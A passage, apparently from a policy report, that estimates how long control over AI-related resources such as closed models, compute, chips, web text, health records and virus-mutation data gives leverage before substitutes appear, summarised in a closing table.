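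Health data are much harder to replace. Researchers can build risk scores without seeing anyone's genome by using published summary statistics, which report how strongly each genetic variant is associated with a disease, but they can't use those statistics to study how one patient's scans changed before a diagnosis. Finland and the United States have other large biobanks, but these also control access. A new biobank would need to recruit hundreds of thousands of volunteers and then wait years for some of them to fall ill.

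Data from experiments that measure which mutations make a virus more dangerous fall somewhere in between. Synthetic data cannot replace results that nobody has measured, but a well-equipped laboratory could repeat the experiments. If that laboratory published its results, the gatekeeper would lose its leverage over everyone.

The durations in the last table are judgements drawn from this evidence. The figures for models and algorithms are based on measurements, while those for data are based mostly on how long it would take to collect a replacement.

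| Resource | Main substitute | How long the leverage may last |
|---|---|---|
| A leading closed model | An open-weight model | Three to seven months for a given ability on most measures, renewed when a better closed model appears |
| Rented compute, for a frontier developer | Other suppliers or its own cluster | While chips are scarce, and until its own capacity arrives |
| Rented compute, for a follower | A smaller cluster and better algorithms | One to two years for a given capability |
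| Advanced chips, for Chinese developers | Huawei's chips or chips abroad | Probably several years for frontier training, less for running models |
| Mathematics and programming data | Synthetic data that a computer can check | Already short |
| General web text | Open collections | Short for older text, longer for current material |
| Health and genetic records | Other biobanks or summary statistics | Many years |
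| Dangerous experimental results in biology | Repeating the experiments | Until another laboratory publishes them |
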